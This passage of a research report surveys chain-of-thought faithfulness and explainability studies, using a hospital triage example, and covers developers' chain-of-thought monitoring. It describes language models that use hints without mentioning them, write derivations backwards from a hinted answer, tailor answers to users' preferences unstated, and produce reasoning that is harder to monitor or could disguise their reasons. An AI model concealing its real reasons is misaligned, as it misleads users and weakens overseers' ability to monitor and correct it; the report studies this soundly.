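To measure how often researchers rely on reasoning text, they also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that mention chain of thought in the abstract. In 21.7 percent, a central method or safety claim depended on the text reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 of 35. In the 2025 version of the paper, the overall share was 24.4 percent, and the share for autonomous systems was 17 of 27 papers, compared with 14 of 37 now. The exact shares are uncertain, but such reliance was common in both versions.

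Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but test their faithfulness before presenting them as explanations.

### The reply that silence is not unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models rarely mention hints but argue that this makes the written reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any short description of it has to leave things out. They applied other tests to the cases that count as unfaithful under the hint test.

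One test replaces the reasoning with three dots, and a chain passes if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed. The share reached 60 percent for one small model with the black squares, and 72 percent in a smaller set of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen-3-32B.

Another test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without writing out any reasoning. A chain passes if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer. At least half of the testable chains from the smallest Llama model passed, but the other steps in those chains could all be irrelevant.

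Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains leading to the hinted answer would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma at *k* = 16, but below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and the black squares, it barely rose as *k* increased. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from limiting the amount of explanation.

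This result is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its attempts has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who reads one chain still has only a 13 percent chance of learning about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But if a model mentioned a hint in 0.1 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be only 1.6 percent, which would look flat on a graph. Different rates of random mention could therefore explain both patterns.

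Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = *p*(hint, original reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose *p* is 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises *p* to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

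When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect. When the hint was the metadata, which gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger.

So the reasoning affected the decision. But the hint may have led the model to argue for C, and that argument may then have led it to choose C. In that case, the text is a real cause of the answer, but the reader can't learn from it why the model argued for C. The direct effects are also evidence against the idea that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes Turpin and colleagues' study as testing and rejecting that idea.

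Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to check whether each chain mentioned the hint, but it was unreliable. Its answers matched their own labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. They repeated the tests with the three dots and the forgotten steps using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions didn't change.

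METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of how the model reasoned.

This defence doesn't hold for every reader. A developer who wants to catch a model planning to cheat may need only one sentence that mentions the plan. But a patient who asks why the hospital made them wait needs to know what decided their own case, and a scratchpad that is useful to the developer could leave that out.

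### Leaving a reason out and stating a false one

Suppose the family's worry pushed the triage model towards "immediate", but the model's written reasoning mentions only the blood pressure. The reasoning is incomplete if the blood pressure also affected the decision, and gives a false reason if changing the blood pressure would have made no difference. If it also says that the family's worry played no part, that claim is false.

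The hint test shows that the model used the hint and didn't mention it. It doesn't show whether the reasons the model did give were false or only incomplete, since they may also have affected the answer. To show that a stated reason is false, researchers would have to change that reason and find that the answer stays the same.

Barez and colleagues report a clearer example from Lindsey and colleagues. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 by using an invented intermediate value of 0.8. Its internal features indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would fit, so the written derivation presented the calculation in the wrong direction.

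An omission isn't always easy to distinguish from a false explanation. Barez and colleagues treat hidden shortcuts as omissions, including the one a model used to add 36 and 59. But the model's written explanation also described carrying the one. If the model didn't do that, the explanation is false, even if its arithmetic is correct.

A model's written reasoning can mention the user's preferences without saying that the model decided to fit its answer to them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, checked whether the reasoning stated such a decision. In one scenario, the model discusses a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt includes information about the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's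 email, and is either a plain summary or raw material from which the model has to infer the preference.

For all 15 open models, the written reasoning included the decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when the preference was explicit. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A triage model that retrieves a patient's record through a tool could be affected in the same way, but nobody tested that.

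These figures probably include some answers that the cue didn't influence, where the model had no influence to report. Every scenario had two sides, and between 43 and 58 percent of the counted answers took the user's side, so some would have matched the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model hadn't committed to a view without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

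Readers may also see less than the model writes, because reasoning models usually separate their thinking text from the answer they show the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where 12 open models had followed a misleading hint and searched both the thinking text and the answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
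| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed most mentions of the hint. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a model can use without referring to the hint. The thinking texts are much longer than the answers, so they are more likely to contain accidental matches, which may account for part of the difference.

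### One set of cases, three faithfulness rates

The method used to decide whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint can change the result as much as the choice of model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The cases came from 12 open models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

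- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it had missed, gave 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 percent.

The difference depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Cases | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
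|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Information about the grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For hints that gave someone's opinion, the search and vote accepted 883 cases that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only 2 that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. This makes sense if a model writes that a professor favours C, then argues for C on other grounds without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason.

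The choice of classifier also changed which model looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the search and vote, at 98.9 percent, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 percent with the search and vote and 74.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Both scores are far above the 39 percent Chen and colleagues reported, but their study also used different prompts and another version of the model.

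Whether a text mentions a hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason are different questions, and each could have a definite answer. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion better than Young's, which is that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can measure. Claude Sonnet 4 read only the text, so it could judge what the model presented as a reason but not what influenced the model.

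A faithfulness rate describes a set of cases under one definition of faithfulness, not any single piece of reasoning. The 82.6 percent rate, for example, comes only from exam questions where a planted hint changed the model's answer, so it doesn't give the probability that a triage model's reasoning about one patient is faithful.

### What happens when researchers edit the reasoning

Unlike the hint test, which changes the question, other tests keep the question and change the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, replaced it with dots, or reworded it.

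In one question, the model's written reasoning clearly affected its answer. The question said that 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model continued from the altered sentence, calculated 6 percent, and chose 4.67 percent from the list of answers.

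The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests the model wasn't just benefiting from extra computation while it wrote. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, so the exact phrasing probably didn't hide information the model needed.

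However, easy questions produce low results on this test. Without any reasoning, the model got 82 to 96 percent of the science questions right but only 28 percent of the algebra problems. A model that can answer without the text will often give the same answer when part of the text is missing. This may also help explain why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later examined whether this finding holds for other models.

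Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simpler version to 16 recent models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They then gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it returned the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score combines the two:

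- score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters), mathematics | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini, mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini, judging reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty call a model's reasoning genuine if it improves accuracy and the individual steps matter. They call it scaffolding if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters, and decoration if it doesn't improve accuracy and the steps don't matter. They classify GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews as decoration.

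The label "decoration" is too strong. One review called a film "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences that all supported a negative verdict. Removing any one of them leaves four that support the same verdict, and the model can also reread the review. Low necessity shows that the model could reach its answer without that sentence, but the sentence may still give a true reason for the answer.

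Another of their experiments supports this reading. When reviews contained conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to 28–35 percent for three models that had mostly scored low. Individual steps seem to matter more when they contain different information.

The results for o4-mini raise a different doubt, because the altered prompts may often have produced replies that the software couldn't read as answers. The reviews had only two possible labels, so a coin toss would match the original answer half the time, but with one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched it only 1.6 percent of the time. A model that had merely lost useful information shouldn't do that much worse than chance. If unreadable replies caused the low match rate, the high necessity is weak evidence about reasoning.

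Kimi-K2.5 has the same problem. Without reasoning, it got 3 percent of the reviews right with one prompt and none with three others. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it can't judge reviews without writing out its steps, but a model that couldn't judge them should still get about half right by guessing. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics are more convincing, because a model is unlikely to guess correctly when a problem has many possible answers.

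Asking for better reasons made little difference. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

A step's position can also matter. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and measures the effect on the answer. It calls the point where a step has the most influence the reasoning horizon. According to Basu and Chakraborty, influence disappears about 70 to 85 percent of the way through the text. If so, the final sentences, which often summarise the reasons, may affect the answer least.

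### Hidden dependence between steps

A sentence can influence the answer and still misrepresent how. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, therefore compare two patterns. One records which earlier steps logically support each later step. The other measures, from the model's probabilities, how much each step actually depends on the earlier ones. The share of dependence that logical support doesn't explain is their measure of unfaithfulness:

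- unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the stated support / total dependence

Suppose the triage model writes that the family is worried, that the patient's blood pressure is very low, and that the patient needs immediate care because of the low blood pressure. In this written reasoning, only the blood pressure supports the conclusion. If removing the sentence about the family makes the conclusion much less likely, the model also relied on that sentence.

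On mathematics and multi-step questions, Liu and colleagues found more unfaithfulness when the model was less certain of its answer. Unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was correct, so a right answer is poor evidence of faithful reasoning. But the measure of unfaithfulness can pick up harmless influences. For example, an earlier sentence may make a later one more likely because it introduced a name or symbol, even if it isn't a hidden reason for the later one.

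Researchers can also look for the reasons inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions both directly and after writing a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features active just before the answer in both cases, then removed those features and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

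Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active features, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-average overlap, 54 percent had an above-average effect, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that some important shared features didn't correspond to anything in the written reasoning.

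The test covers only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It therefore provides little evidence about the hard problems where a chain of thought changes the answer, which are also where a reader might most want to rely on that reasoning.

### What developers disclose

Developers mainly use reasoning text to watch for harmful behaviour, so they tend to report its monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect such behaviour from the text. Monitorability is different from faithfulness, because a model that openly plans to cheat is easy to monitor even if its text leaves out other influences on its decisions.

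Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. They looked for five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how it does on a range of faithfulness tests
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
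- how much the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions alone

Each of these had been reported by at least one of the three developers, but none had reported them all. Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its safety reports. Most of the figures come from the developers' private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce or compare them.

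In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, and that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported similar difficulties with some of their newest models, although Google DeepMind says the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon remains readable and informative.

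Models' growing ability to work without written reasoning matters for explanation as well as monitoring. A model that needs the text to solve a problem has to do at least some of its work there, but if it can solve the problem without the text, what it writes may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Davies and Bearman also note that Astra has more control over what its reasoning says. They caution that this doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, since a model may be able to disguise its reasons without doing so.

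### Reasoning text and the four questions

A chain of thought does better than a score on some of the four questions at the start of this report, but not on the one that matters most to someone who wants to know why the model made its decision.

| Question | Score | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software produce it as stated? | Often easy to check by repeating the calculation | A saved record can show that the text came before the answer, but a user may see only a summary |
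| Does it mean what it appears to mean? | Depends on a label that someone else chose | Usually readable without a label, though a sentence can mention a factor without presenting it as a reason |
| Did the decision depend on what it names? | Unknown without an intervention | Unknown without an intervention, on the input or on the text |
| Can the recipient check it? | Often requires the model's internals or many outcomes | Many claims concern the input, so anyone who can rerun the model can test them |

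The last row is the strongest argument for reasoning text. Unlike a probe reading, the sentence about blood pressure gives people an experiment they can run just by sending requests to the model. A hospital engineer can change the blood pressure from 68/40 to 120/80, let the model write new reasoning, and see whether it still chooses "immediate".

That test can refute the reason the model gave, but it can't find a reason the model left out. To discover the worried family's influence, the engineer would have to suspect it already or test every sentence in the note. An attribution is more useful here because it assigns a number to every word, including those missing from the model's written reasoning. If the attribution gave the family a high score but the chain of thought left them out, the engineer would at least know which sentence to delete first.

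## What can a person check, and does it help?

A hospital engineer can test the triage model's reason for a decision by changing the blood pressure in a note and rerunning the model. A nurse still needs to examine the man with chest pressure to test whether the decision was right, but the examination won't show why the model made it.

People can also check whether an answer fits its explanation, which is easier but shows less. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people an alien's symptoms, made-up rules for treating them and a list of recommended drugs, then asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms. A nurse could similarly check an answer against the rule "very low blood pressure means immediate". An answer that followed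 the rule would pass even if the rule was bad medicine or the model had never used it.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. The improvement they mean is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

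Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI predicts whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution probably takes exponentially long but checking one is quick.

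The route drawn through the maze would be just as useful if the AI had found it by working backwards from the exit. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness, or whether an explanation shows how the AI reached its answer, largely irrelevant when someone has a single decision to make.

How much a person can verify also depends on the question. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, a person can see that it fails, but another route may exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld predict that showing a route to one exit won't help much, while showing the shortest routes to all three will. The question also affects how much highlighted words help. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography is enough to confirm the answer. Highlighting praise for the special effects in a film review doesn't show that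 the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In the other 24 tasks, people working with the AI did so in only three, and in those three they also did so without an explanation.

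But the two groups of tasks also differ in the kinds of questions involved. The five successes come from mazes, trivia and other questions whose answers someone can look up or work out. Many of the failures involve forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The list can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the explanations and how much from the kind of question.

### When the reason matters even if the answer is right

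Fok and Weld limit their claim to people who decide individual cases with an AI's advice. They suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model.

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who has large debts and no income. A loan officer can check that the refusal is sensible. But the model may have refused because of the applicant's neighbourhood, which is closely linked to ethnicity in that city. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know this, because the model will also refuse people from that neighbourhood who could easily repay. An explanation that cites the debts would help the officer check the decision, but it would mislead the auditor about how the model made it.

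Other decisions can't be checked in time. Nobody can know on the day of a hearing whether a defendant will reoffend. Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, propose that an AI system should also make predictions that people can check. For example, a model that forecasts an illness from a brain scan might also estimate the patient's age. A large error in the age would be a sign that something was wrong with the scan or the model, though an accurate age would be much weaker evidence that the forecast was right.

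### What people do with confidence scores and explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. Its 1,626 online workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each version of the experiment. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers.

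On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw highlights of the words behind its answer reached 88 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, highlights helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

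One of the researchers wrote the explanations for the law questions as short arguments, partly condensed from a textbook, so they contained no information about the model's reasons. Those results show how persuasive arguments affect people's decisions. Faithful explanations may affect them differently.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. One likely reason is that the AI was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so disagreeing with it was usually a mistake.

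Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197. One tool, SHAP, calculates Shapley values. The other builds models that add up a separate curve for each feature, which users can inspect. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied 23 data scientists and found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious. Their study describes working habits, so we can't tell from it how many errors that caution prevents.

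Knowing the subject helps people catch an AI's mistakes a little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers used an AI's suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online workers 75.5 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

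People may need the most help where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which the AI's confidence was low. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people more accurate on the 46 questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. People who worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this pattern.

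In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and the two documents it had used. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

| What people saw besides the documents | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
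|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups weren't significant. People reported using the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source. Explanations apparently replaced some of this checking, since 83 percent of people with no explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups.

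Warren and colleagues credit the documents with helping people evaluate the AI. But every group had them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants may also have misunderstood the certainty score. For example, the AI judged a claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty". That figure was calculated from the entropy of the model's output and wasn't the chance that the verdict was right.

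### When explanations helped

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, treated checking an explanation as work that people do only if it seems worth the effort. In five experiments with 731 people, they varied the payment and the difficulty of both the task and the explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations partly because the explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

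*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations based on the input's features reduced people's reliance on wrong advice for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Someone who could almost answer a question alone can probably see when a highlighted feature doesn't support the AI's answer, but this is much more difficult to judge on a hard question.

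An explanation can also help by leaving some of the work to the user. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments with partial explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. People finished faster with explanations, but the explanations didn't reduce the errors that come from relying too heavily on the automated system, and sometimes increased them.

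Users' ratings are a poor guide to which explanations help them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes from earlier research that encouraging people to deliberate can make them rely less on wrong advice, even though they rate the experience less favourably. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated the explanations of the verdict as more useful than a verdict and certainty score alone, but they used wrong verdicts about as often in both cases.

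Behavioural measures also need careful interpretation. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several in use, including accuracy, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Fok and Weld point out that following wrong advice isn't always a mistake. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 99.999 percent, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

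People who can always tell when an AI is right may still make poor decisions, because they have to rely on their own judgement when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 10 percent of the time. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone will then be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of cases, while someone who is 50 percent accurate alone will be right in only 55 percent.

### Turning a reason into a test

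If a stated reason is correct, editing what it names should change the model's choice, so anyone who can query the model can test it. The right edit depends on the exact claim.

| Claim about the triage decision | Edit | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The low blood pressure was necessary | Change 68/40 to 120/80 | The model still chooses "immediate" |
| The low blood pressure was enough | Make everything else in the note normal | The model chooses another category |
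| The family's worry made no difference | Delete the sentence about the family | The probability of "immediate" changes |
| The model weighed the case carefully | None | None |

The last claim would sound reasonable whatever the model decided, and no query could refute it. For the others, the tester should decide beforehand how large a change counts. The edited note also has to be consistent. If the tester changes the blood pressure to normal but leaves in a statement that it has collapsed, the model's answer will be hard to interpret.

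A simulatability test applies the same idea to a whole explanation. After reading it, a nurse predicts what the model will do with several other patients, and the tester compares the predictions with the model's answers. The tester also needs predictions from nurses who haven't read the explanation, because a nurse could predict many of a good triage model's answers from medical knowledge alone.

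### How Faithful Agentic XAI tests claims

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated tests of this kind. In agentic XAI (explainable AI), a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them on another model, called the target model, and turns the results into an answer in words. Their method, FAX, adds a check before the user sees the answer:

1. The language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims specific enough to test.
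2. It records the support for each claim. Claims that rest only on Shapley values or on the language model's general knowledge need testing.
3. It plans up to three tests for each of these claims, preferably tests whose outcome the claim predicts.
4. The software runs the target model on edited inputs, and the language model marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. The language model writes the final explanation. It can keep corroborated claims, removes or rewrites refuted ones, and omits inconclusive ones or presents them as uncertain.

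The main experiments used Crafter, a computer game that requires long-term planning. Kim and colleagues trained three models to play it. One got extra rewards for finding diamonds, one got rewards for collecting items, and one got penalties for attacking monsters. A draft explanation might be that a model made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. To test this, FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted.

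That verdict can be too harsh, because the model may have had another sufficient reason besides the iron. A corroborated claim also has limited support, since it may have passed only one test in one situation.

### What the score of 0.46 measures

To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction contains a claim, an edit to the game state and the action the explanation implies after the edit. The software then runs the game-playing model on each edited state, and the score is the share of predictions that match the model's actions. Across 41 scenarios, FAX averaged 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best competing method, a dashboard that displays the tools' results directly.

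If two of the five predictions come true, the explanation scores 0.4, but this doesn't mean that 40 percent of its statements are true. It might contain a dozen statements, many of which don't imply any particular action. The evaluating model can also derive a wrong prediction from a true statement, or a correct one from a false statement. Each explanation gets its own set of tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. For these reasons, Kim and colleagues use the score only to compare methods under the same evaluator.

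Readers would find it hard to tell the methods apart by their writing. Without the claim tests, the system's explanations scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.17 for faithfulness. When the language model reflected on its draft and rewrote it, the faithfulness score rose only to 0.18. When FAX and this rewriting method started from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

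Testing claims is the most likely reason for the improvement, but FAX also queried the target model more often, and Kim and colleagues didn't give another method the same number of extra queries. The evaluation may also favor FAX, because both check explanations by editing the game state. No people took part, so nobody yet knows whether FAX helps a reader predict what a model will do.

General knowledge can inflate simulatability scores on more familiar problems. On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where random guessing would score 0.5, a language model without explanation tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The language model could probably guess from general knowledge how a typical model would treat a patient's glucose level, for example. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each target model and retrained it, FAX scored 0.71,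 while the language model without tools fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its table.

Other quality scores for explanations are just as easy to misread. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about an image incorrectly and then explained its answer. The explanation received 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 on three automatic measures. The perfect score was for how strongly the explanation supported the model's answer over the alternatives, which an explanation can do even when the answer is wrong.

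Hossain and colleagues asked 16 AI researchers and practitioners to look for problems in such explanations and their scores. In ten minutes, participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with an interactive tool that filtered cases by score, compared with 1.69 with a spreadsheet-style display of the same kinds of information. The researchers didn't independently check whether the problems were real.

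### What each person can check

Each person's access limits which of these checks they can make.

| Person | Typical access | Checks on the decision | Checks on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The decision, perhaps an explanation, and their own knowledge of the facts | Whether the facts about them are correct | Whether it fits those facts |
| Professional user | The full input and sometimes repeated queries | Whether other evidence supports it, such as an examination | Whether a few edits to this case have the predicted effect |
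| Outside auditor | Repeated queries and perhaps records of outcomes | How often the model is wrong, and for which groups | Whether the same edit changes decisions across many cases |
| Developer | The input, unlimited queries, the weights and the activations | The same as the auditor, with more data | All of these, plus interventions inside the model |

A person affected by a model's decision can check only a little, but those checks can still change the outcome. A patient who notices a copying error in his blood pressure reading has good grounds to request a new decision, though he can't tell whether the model relied on that number.

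A nurse may be able to test the model's explanation by editing the note and running the model again, but each test takes time away from patients. If examining the man is quicker, that is the better choice for this decision. The hospital can test the explanations later, when nobody is waiting for care.

An auditor can test for discrimination by neighbourhood without the model's weights. It may be enough to submit thousands of applications twice, changing only the address, and compare the answers. The auditor also needs assurance that the bank uses the same model for real applicants. Even then, the audit could miss an effect that appears only with a combination of features nobody thought to test.

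The developer can check the most but may not want to share what it finds. In a talk described in a post on the *Statistical Modeling* blog, Ulrike Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. In an adversarial setting such as a loan refusal, the company has little reason to reveal the real cause, because applicants could then change just enough to get approved. Since attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, the company can choose a result that is faithful by some definition but hides important information. An applicant who receives only a letter has to rely on the company's choice, unlike an auditor who can query the model.

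## Can a system be built so that its score is the explanation?

An applicant who receives only a letter could still check the decision if the letter contained the whole model. Most models are far too large for that, but a points table fits on a page. In this invented table for hospital triage, 5 or more points mean "immediate", 3 or 4 mean "urgent" and fewer mean "non-urgent".

| Finding | Points | The man with chest pressure |
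|---|---|---|
| Upper blood pressure reading below 90 | 3 | 3 |
| Cold, clammy skin | 2 | 2 |
| Chest pressure or pain | 2 | 2 |
| Seizing or unresponsive | 5 | 0 |
| Aged 65 or over | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

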